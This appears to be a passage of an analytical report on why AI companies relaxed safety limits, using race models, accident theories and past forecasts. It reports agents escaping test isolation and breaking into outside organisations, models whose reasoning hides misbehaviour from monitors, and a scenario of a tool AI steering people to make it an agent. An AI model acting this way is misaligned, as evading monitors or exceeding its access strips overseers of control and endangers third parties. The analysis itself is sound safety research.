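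In February, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had been more cheerful about competing with Google. "I want people to know that we made them dance", he said (Bove (2023), *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*). Later that year he attributed the remark to "exuberance" (The Decoder (2023), *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search*).

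These are the most direct statements of commercial pressure on record, but they concern the decision to release chatbots at all. Of the limits compared, only Microsoft's cap on Bing Chat conversations is a fair example of fixing things later, because Microsoft imposed it after testers had found the problem in public.

Jan Leike, who had helped write OpenAI's 2022 plan for alignment research and later led that work, made a more general complaint. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He was well placed to know, but he had also been disagreeing with the company's leaders, and in this remark he did not link the pressure to any one limit.

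### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out mathematically how competition could lead careful people to take risks. In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some ability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

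The winner's level of safety is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it does not, there is a disaster, which every team values at 0. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. A team does not mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Take two teams that know each other's abilities, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win only by choosing a level below s − D. It compares two options:

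1. It undercuts the leader by as little as possible and wins. Its AI then works with a probability just under s − D, so its expected value is just under s − D.
2. It lets the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower values that at 1 − e, so its expected value is s(1 − e).

Undercutting is worthwhile only if s − D is greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s × e > D, or s > D/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to D/e, or complete safety if D/e is 1 or more, without making undercutting worthwhile. This matches the formula Armstrong and colleagues give for when abilities are public.

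With a lead of 0.3 and the highest enmity, e = 1, the leader can set safety no higher than 0.3 without giving the follower a reason to undercut it, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If e falls to 0.5, the leader can raise safety to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. At that level, the follower's expected payoff is 0.3 whether it undercuts or not, so it gains nothing by undercutting.

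More competitors make disaster more likely because the lead is usually smaller. If e is 1 and each team's ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.9, the paper's formula gives an average chance of disaster of 70% with two teams and 85% with five. Surprisingly, the chance with two teams would fall to 55% if neither knew anyone's ability, including its own.

Anthropic's 2026 policy follows similar logic. The company promises to delay if it has a clear lead, but not if it is in a close race with careless rivals. If the leading US companies are close together, as Amodei says, then D is small and the model would predict little safety.

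The model leaves out a great deal, some of which its authors listed. Teams may be unsure of each other's abilities, dislike some rivals more than others, or misjudge how safe they are. In the model, the race also has a single winner and a single prize, whereas AI companies release a new AI model every few months and share the market. In his email, Schillace assumed something like a single prize. Nadella's later retreat suggests that the prize for a chatbot in a search engine was smaller than Microsoft had thought, but a false belief about the prize can still make people hurry.

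The model also leaves out laws and customers. In it, precautions only slow a team down, but some customers prefer a careful company. Axios reported that Anthropic's app went to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company refused the Pentagon. The companies can also influence the rules of their race. Tegmark told Axios, "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place". He said the companies had spent years stalling regulation, and that the competition might not have escalated if they had pushed to make their voluntary commitments law.

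### Telling pressure from learning

A company that gave in to pressure and one that had learned its limit was unnecessary would probably publish the same announcement, with a sentence about progress on safety. Other evidence could separate them:

- The company ran a test before the change that could have gone against it, and published the result.
- It stated in advance what result would make it keep the limit or bring it back.
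- It tightened its limits when the evidence was bad, even if that cost money.
- Internal records show what its own safety staff advised.

OpenAI's caps on GPT-3's output meet the first condition. Claude Code mostly meets it too, because the experiment with paid testers could have shown that people caught more than the classifier did. Anthropic then extended the change to most of its apps, but the evidence for that step is weaker because the data came from programming.

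The evidence was weaker in the other cases. Microsoft published no error rates when it raised Bing Chat's cap, and OpenAI gave Codex internet access with no new evidence that doing so was safe. OpenAI added memory to ChatGPT two years before the four groups of researchers published their tests of memory and sycophancy. The developers had measured the benefits of outcome reward by 2024, but Anthropic published its strongest evidence of harm 14 months after o1 was released.

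Anthropic's 2023 policy met the second condition better than anything else in the comparison, because it specified tests that would trigger a pause. Anthropic then found that the test results were unclear. It treated this as one of its reasons to drop its promise to pause, although unclear evidence of danger could also have been a reason to keep it. The decision is hard to explain as learning alone, especially since Anthropic's executives also mentioned competitors.

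On the third condition, the companies' actions in 2026 count in their favour. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview and later delayed pretraining. A company that responded only to revenue would probably not have taken these steps, although both companies also faced political pressure after the break-ins.

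Internal records are the rarest kind of evidence. Google's review of Bard is the best example, and even there the people involved disagree about what happened. Until similar documents become public for ChatGPT, Codex or Claude, outsiders will have to judge motives mostly from the timing of events.

Commercial pressure cannot be the whole explanation for why the limits gave way, because an organisation that sells nothing made the same mistake. The British AI Security Institute had not updated an old judgement about risk, and its agents misbehaved online as a result.

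### Drift without a decision

Two theories of industrial accidents help explain the cases in which nobody seems to have decided to take a risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, but the shuttles came back safely. Each time, engineers judged the damage acceptable and came to expect it on the next flight. Vaughan argued that the managers were following what had become the normal rules, and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

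The British institute's mistake fits this pattern well. Internet access had been acceptable with earlier models, so the institute kept treating it as acceptable. The events at OpenAI that summer fit too. Agents in training reached the internet in May, some staff noticed, nothing terrible seemed to follow, and the tests continued. A programmer who clicks "don't ask again" after approving hundreds of harmless commands is doing much the same thing on a smaller scale.

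The idea is a poor fit for the change to Anthropic's promise to pause. Anthropic debated the change for about a year, then announced and defended it, and people inside and outside the company understood that it was a departure. The idea is also a poor fit for internet access for Codex, which Altman announced with a warning about the risks.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, gave commercial pressure a larger role. In *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), he described work as moving within three boundaries: bankruptcy, a workload staff cannot bear, and accidents. Managers steer away from bankruptcy and workers steer away from overwork, which tends to push the organisation towards accidents. Often nobody knows exactly where the accident boundary is until somebody crosses it.

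Permission prompts fit Rasmussen's model almost perfectly. They slowed work that Anthropic was selling and tired the people who had to answer them, so the company and its users had separate reasons to want fewer. The model also explains why learning and pressure are so hard to tell apart. Every uneventful week looks like evidence that a limit can safely be relaxed a little further. It may be, but people would also see uneventful weeks just before they reached the boundary of safe operation.

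### From ban to setting to default

Several limits were relaxed in the same three stages. At first the product could not do something, or did it only with a person's approval. Then the company let users choose the freer behaviour, usually with a warning, and later made it the default. Claude Code went through all three stages. Users could switch off the approval prompts early on, auto mode became an option in March 2026, and by August it was the default on most plans. Codex had reached only the second stage by May 2026, when internet access was still off unless the user turned it on. Memory in ChatGPT skipped the second stage, because it was on from the beginning for those who had it.

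The optional stage moves responsibility for the risk from the company to users, who have read or clicked past a warning. It also gives the company data about what users want. Anthropic could report that most users had already switched off or loosened the prompts, which made a strong case for changing the default. But people who loosen a setting differ from people who leave it alone. The new default also applied to those who had kept the prompts, including some who had never thought about the setting and others who wanted to check every command.

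A default matters more than an option because most people never change their settings. A company that changes a default therefore decides for nearly everyone who has not already chosen a setting.

### Why two kinds of limit became stricter

Some limits became stricter. Anthropic brought back restricted access for its most dangerous models in April 2026, and both companies isolated their tests more strictly after July. In each case the danger was concrete. Mythos Preview had found thousands of real vulnerabilities, and the escaped agents had broken into organisations that could complain, call the police or talk to Congress. By contrast, the harm may go unnoticed when a chatbot with memory flatters its user into a bad decision.

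The stricter limits also cost the companies fewer sales. Removing the internet connection from a hacking test does not affect what customers buy, and Anthropic could still sell most of its model's capabilities under a restricted release. This fits the commercial explanation, that companies are strictest where strictness costs them the least money. But that explanation is incomplete, because the pauses in training and the new monitoring were expensive, and OpenAI accepted significant delays to its research.

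Governments also had more influence over Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The US government took Fable 5 off the market for most of June and asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6. No government did anything comparable when OpenAI gave ChatGPT memory or Codex internet access.

These seven cases cannot show what share of safety limits survive, because companies don't announce the limits they quietly keep, and few people write about them. OpenAI, for example, still reviews national security applications one at a time, years after it stopped doing so for everyone else.

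## Whether the relaxation could have been predicted

Several people wrote years in advance that limits like these would not last. But someone who expects every safety measure to fail will be right about each one that does, so a correct forecast alone does not show foresight. A prediction deserves credit only if someone made it before the event, named the limit and gave the right mechanism. Dates and other specifics should count for more than general pessimism.

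### Gwern's two arguments

The writer Gwern made the fullest forecast in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), a response to Karnofsky's proposal that powerful AI should give advice and leave the actions to people. He expected companies to abandon that arrangement because systems that act are more valuable and also become more capable, since choosing actions improves their learning and computation. He has since revised the essay, which now mentions GPT-3 and GPT-4, so some passages are later commentary rather than prediction.

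The economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, an engineering rule that the time taken by one step of a process limits how much you gain by speeding up the others. If a person accounts for half the time a trading program takes to make each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed. As AI gets faster, a human check therefore takes up a larger share of the total time, and removing it increases output more. Suppose an agent does a job in nine minutes and its user spends one minute approving the result. Skipping the approval would cut the total time by 10%. If a new model does the job in 54 seconds, the user's minute is more than half the total, and skipping the approval would more than double the output.

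Gwern also thought that people would get worse at checking. His example was advanced chess, in which people play with the help of a computer. In the 1990s grandmasters chose most of their own moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the moves it suggested. By about 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. A person at that stage introduces more errors than they correct. He saw signs of a similar problem in the US Air Force, which was struggling to find enough people to oversee its drones and risked having those people approve actions without properly checking them.

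He didn't think the change was inevitable everywhere. He thought regulation or fear of rare disasters could slow or stop it, and that customers would not prefer agents considerably worse than tools.

The argument about intelligence was more original. An agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, so with enough training it should match any tool. It can often do better, because learning and thinking involve many choices:

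- While answering a question, a system can choose which parts of the input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing, and when to consult a memory, a database or the internet.
- During training, it can choose which examples to learn from.
- It can help to design its own network or the next one.
- In the outside world, it can choose which experiment to run.

Suppose the right answer changes from no to yes somewhere between 0 and 1, and a system has to find that point to within a thousandth. It will need roughly a thousand examples if their positions are random, but only about ten if it can choose the positions, starting with the midpoint and then repeatedly taking the midpoint of whichever half contains the change.

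Gwern's best example was AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, because it could then explore positions that no human game contained.

### How the arguments compare with the record

Gwern's economic argument proved very accurate. He identified human approval of actions as the limit under pressure, and Anthropic later replaced that limit in Claude Code for much the same reasons he gave. Approval prompts slowed the work, and the people answering them caught few dangerous commands. He had described a fairly similar pattern in chess ten years earlier.

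His condition about quality held too. ChatGPT's plugins let a model act in 2023, but few customers wanted them. Willison wrote that coding agents became very noticeably more useful in November 2025, and in 2026 he argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had found product-market fit. Anthropic made auto mode the default nine months after the agents improved. The pressure to remove the human check seems to have become strong only once the agents were good.

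The argument about intelligence is harder to judge, because for several years it looked wrong. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* calls 2018 to 2023 the era of scaling up text prediction. OpenAI increased this kind of training by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Much of its progress came from this training, in which a model learns to predict a fixed collection of text and does not choose its examples or run experiments.

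The computer scientist Boaz Barak defended the opposing view in 2023. He thought that a model's intelligence depends mainly on how much computation goes into it. In his view, predicting static data is the best use of that computation, because a developer cannot run trillions of training steps if the model has to act and wait for a reward at each one. He compared the underlying model, which accounts for 99.9% of the computation, to a forklift. Developers can then turn this model into a chatbot or a trading agent with a little further training and some instructions.

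After 2023, the evidence increasingly supported Gwern's view. SemiAnalysis wrote in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI had used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that 18 months of gains had come only from the later stages of training, especially more reinforcement learning. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimated that the scale of reinforcement learning had almost matched that of text prediction for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, and possibly for GPT-5. If so, Barak's 99.9% figure was out of date within about two years.

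Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up around the time developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning. But developers also started giving models more computation to answer each question and having them write out their reasoning, so it is hard to separate the causes. One of the four measures, based on a test that allowed models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggested that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on that kind of work.

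Gwern was right that letting a system choose how long to compute would make it more capable, since o1 improved when it had more time to reason. WebGPT also fits his argument, because OpenAI gave the model a browser to make its answers more accurate, before there was any product to sell. But much of his essay is about networks that choose their own training examples or help design other networks. Barak described the chatbots of 2023 better, because those methods improved them less than plain prediction on a huge scale did.

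The two views are closer on safety limits than they seem. Barak accepted that people would build useful agents, and he did not argue that a person must always approve their actions. If he was right that an agent is a thin layer on top of a predictor, then a company with a good tool can turn it into an agent quickly and cheaply. His view therefore explains why tools came first, but it does not imply that they would remain tools.

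### Armstrong's argument

Stuart Armstrong had suggested a stranger mechanism in *Tools want to become agents* (2014):

1. Somebody asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have.
2. One of those resources, and perhaps the most powerful, is the AI itself.
3. The best plan for almost any goal is therefore to turn the AI into an agent that pursues it.

This plan gets better as the AI becomes more capable. The plan would not have to call explicitly for an agent. It could produce one as a side effect, or lead people to consult the AI so often, and follow its advice so faithfully, that the AI was in effect already acting.

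One commenter objected that a tool told to do a limited job and stop would not create an agent, because an agent with a lasting goal does not stop. Armstrong replied that the tool could stop after suggesting a plan, and that plan could still be to build an agent. Another commenter thought the scenario was too vague to be useful. He expected developers to build powerful tools gradually from earlier tools that had not behaved this way. Armstrong agreed that the main question was how far his toy example would generalise.

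So far it has not generalised to the limits that companies relaxed. There is no public sign in any of the seven cases that a model's advice led to the change, and managers and engineers had their own reasons for making it.

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) provides a weak, indirect test of what models recommend. The researchers asked 11 models for ranked advice on what to study, which career to choose, where to invest and what kind of company to start. AI appeared in about 75% of the lists, usually in first place. When the researchers replaced an ordinary job title with a matching AI-related one and changed nothing else, the models' salary estimates rose by about 10%, compared with a real difference of under 3%.

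This is a bias towards AI as a field, and the models could have picked it up from enthusiastic writing in their training data. It is very different from a plan to give the model more power, but it suggests that people who ask an AI system how much to rely on AI should not treat the answer as neutral.

Armstrong's milder version, in which people follow the advice every time, is closer to what happened with permission prompts. The best prediction on his page may be a commenter's question about how to stop people from gradually turning a tool into an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". This describes how Bing Chat's turn limit rose, and how an optional setting became a default, better than the post does.

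### The scores

Other people made forecasts too, some of them only in passing.

| Forecast | Limit it named | Mechanism it gave | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's friends, 2012 | Advice only | People will build agents to get ahead of rivals | Right about the outcome; rivalry explains some cases better than others |
| A systems administrator, 2012 | Advice only | People let a program act once it has proved reliable | Close for Claude Code, poor for Codex |
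| Armstrong, 2014 | Advice only | The AI's best plan is to become an agent | No known case |
| Gwern, 2016 | A person approves actions | The person slows the work and catches little | Right |
| Gwern, 2016 | Advice only | Choosing actions makes a system more capable | Partly right, mainly after 2023 |
| Drexler, 2019 | Boxing | Competition | Right about internet access in products |
| Habryka, 2022 | No web access | WebGPT will encourage imitators | Right about the direction, unclear about the cause |

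Nobody in the table gave a date. This is a serious gap, because a government official who believed Gwern's essay in 2016 would not have known whether to prepare for agents in two years or in thirty. Nor did anyone forecast Anthropic's change to its promise to pause, although the argument about rivals readily applies to it.

Drexler and Karnofsky were each partly right. Drexler's report also argued, in Gwern's summary, that narrow AI tools would win out economically. Companies instead built their best-known products around a few general-purpose models, although people still give those models mostly bounded jobs. Karnofsky correctly expected tools to come first. OpenAI put GPT-3 on sale in 2020, more than four years before Anthropic and OpenAI sold models that could operate a computer. But he also thought that anyone who built an agent would be defying conventional wisdom, and by 2025 building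 agents had become conventional.

Christiano's 2022 view that withholding internet access from AI systems was a poor norm to defend has held up fairly well. Companies met little resistance when they offered that access to customers, and in 2026 the models that OpenAI had tried to isolate reached the internet anyway. The norm still had some value for ordinary coding agents such as Codex.

### What the forecasters missed

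AI systems stayed mostly harmless for longer than the older arguments suggested. Gwern quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning that a tool searching for solutions could find a plan that starts with acquiring computing power and eliminating the people who might interrupt it. From 2020 until 2026, companies sold increasingly capable models, and the known harms were mostly spam, leaked data, bad advice and flattery. The models generally answered and then stopped. By 2023, some longtime followers of the debate were complaining that nobody in it had predicted such intelligent systems with so little drive.

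The years without a disaster made each further relaxation easier to justify. Whenever a company removed a limit and nothing terrible happened, people who had predicted a quick disaster looked wrong, even if they were right about the longer run. The first break-ins at outside organisations came to light in July 2026, after companies had removed most of the limits in the comparison.

The forecasters also did not foresee how openly companies would describe the risks. OpenAI published how often attacks succeeded against agents it was selling, and Anthropic put warnings about its own systems in its prospectus. Karnofsky had blamed greed, which might have suggested that a programmer would deny the danger. The disclosures are useful to customers and researchers, but they may also have made the limits easier to relax, because a company that has published a warning can say that its customers accepted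 the risk.

Some limits came back, which was a smaller surprise. Gwern's exceptions for regulation and fear of disaster could cover the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, but he did not predict anything like it.

### The problem of hindsight

People remember forecasts that came true. In the same discussion of Armstrong's post, a commenter recommended CogPrime, a design connected with the open-source project OpenCog, as the only fully worked-out plan for a machine that could surpass human intelligence. Few people mention that comment now. If CogPrime had succeeded, the comment would be famous and Gwern's essay might be forgotten.

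Limits that held are also easy to forget, so a list of well-known cases will overstate how often limits failed. Few people write about OpenAI's rule that chatbots must disclose that they are AI, or about Codex staying offline by default. The real numbers are unknown, but suppose companies adopted 20 safety limits and dropped five, and people wrote only about those five. Someone who had predicted that all 20 would be dropped would be wrong about 15 of them, yet every well-known case would match the prediction.

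The bias affects explanations as well as forecasts. Gwern's economic mechanism fits the record best, but a good fit is easier to find after seeing the record. A better test would be to list the limits in force on a given date, use the mechanism to predict which will be relaxed, and check the predictions later. Two current limits are good candidates because the mechanism leads to different predictions for them.

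### Human approval of consequential actions

OpenAI's agents still ask the user to confirm some actions that have outside effects. If Gwern was right, the pressure to relax this limit depends on how often the agent has to ask and how much the user adds by answering. We would then expect companies to stop asking about small, frequent actions first. We would expect them to keep asking about large, rare ones, such as moving someone's savings, because a minute of the user's time matters little compared with what is at stake.

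Anthropic has already moved in this direction by making auto mode the default in most Claude apps. A recent review also shows impatience with agents that stop to ask. In November 2026 Willison quoted the programmer Theo Browne's review of GPT-6.2 Astra, which Browne had asked to make a new level for a video game. Two hours later it was waiting for him to say which of two obscurely named files one of its helpers should write to. He complained that no user could understand such questions, let alone have an opinion. One review is thin evidence, and the agent was asking for information, not permission. But a question the user cannot answer sensibly wastes time and protects nobody, and the mechanism implies that such questions will disappear.

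The prediction fails if, at the end of 2028, OpenAI's agents are in heavy use and still ask for approval by default before every routine email and small purchase. It also fails if companies let agents make large bank transfers without approval before they let them make small purchases without it. If agents still ask because a law requires it, that would not show whether the prediction was right, because Gwern named regulation in advance as something that could stop the change.

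### Not training against written reasoning

Companies face much less pressure to relax the rule against rewarding or punishing a model's written reasoning. Customers don't pay for a model that has learned to conceal its reasoning, and Redwood Research's estimates suggest that preventing accidental violations would take few resources. After OpenAI found that it had broken the rule by mistake, it wrote in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that its policy had not changed. The mechanism therefore predicts that companies will keep this rule, at least while breaking it brings no large gain in capability.

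But the rule exists to keep the reasoning readable, and that readability is also under commercial pressure from changes in model design. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) described the ability to monitor written reasoning as an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, the news site The Information reported in early September that OpenAI's Astra used a technique called recurrent depth. Such a model runs part of its network repeatedly before it writes the next word, so it can do more of its thinking in numbers that people cannot read.

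Giving up readable reasoning is attractive because it can make a model more efficient. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, reported that the method OpenAI used to make Astra more efficient alarmed safety experts. Semafor's *OpenAI’s new Astra model has private thoughts* (2026) described the same trade of readable reasoning for greater capability.

The first reports said this was not yet a problem in practice. But OpenAI's system card for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reported that on the company's standard tests, Astra's written reasoning contained less evidence of its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. OpenAI could therefore fully follow its rule about training and still end up with reasoning that is harder to monitor.

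There is some resistance to making models' reasoning less readable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned against a race toward AI systems that cannot be monitored, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). He had also co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to track and report how readable their models' reasoning is. A European code of practice now calls for developers to report this to the EU's AI Office. Reporting does not oblige them to give up a more efficient design, but it makes a decline in readability harder to hide.

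*Astra is hard to monitor* makes the kind of dated forecast that was missing in 2016. It gives a very high chance that within a year, monitoring written reasoning will no longer be able to do the job OpenAI now relies on it for. The forecast will be wrong if, in autumn 2027, such monitoring still reliably catches serious misbehaviour in OpenAI's newest models. Guan and colleagues published most of their test data and code for measuring the results, so outsiders can run similar tests on any model whose reasoning they can see.

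Two other outcomes would count against the idea that commercial pressure drives the relaxation. A leading company might give up a large, proven gain in efficiency to keep its models' reasoning readable, and stick to that decision while its rivals took the gain. Or companies might openly start to reward and punish their models' written reasoning even though doing so gained them almost nothing.
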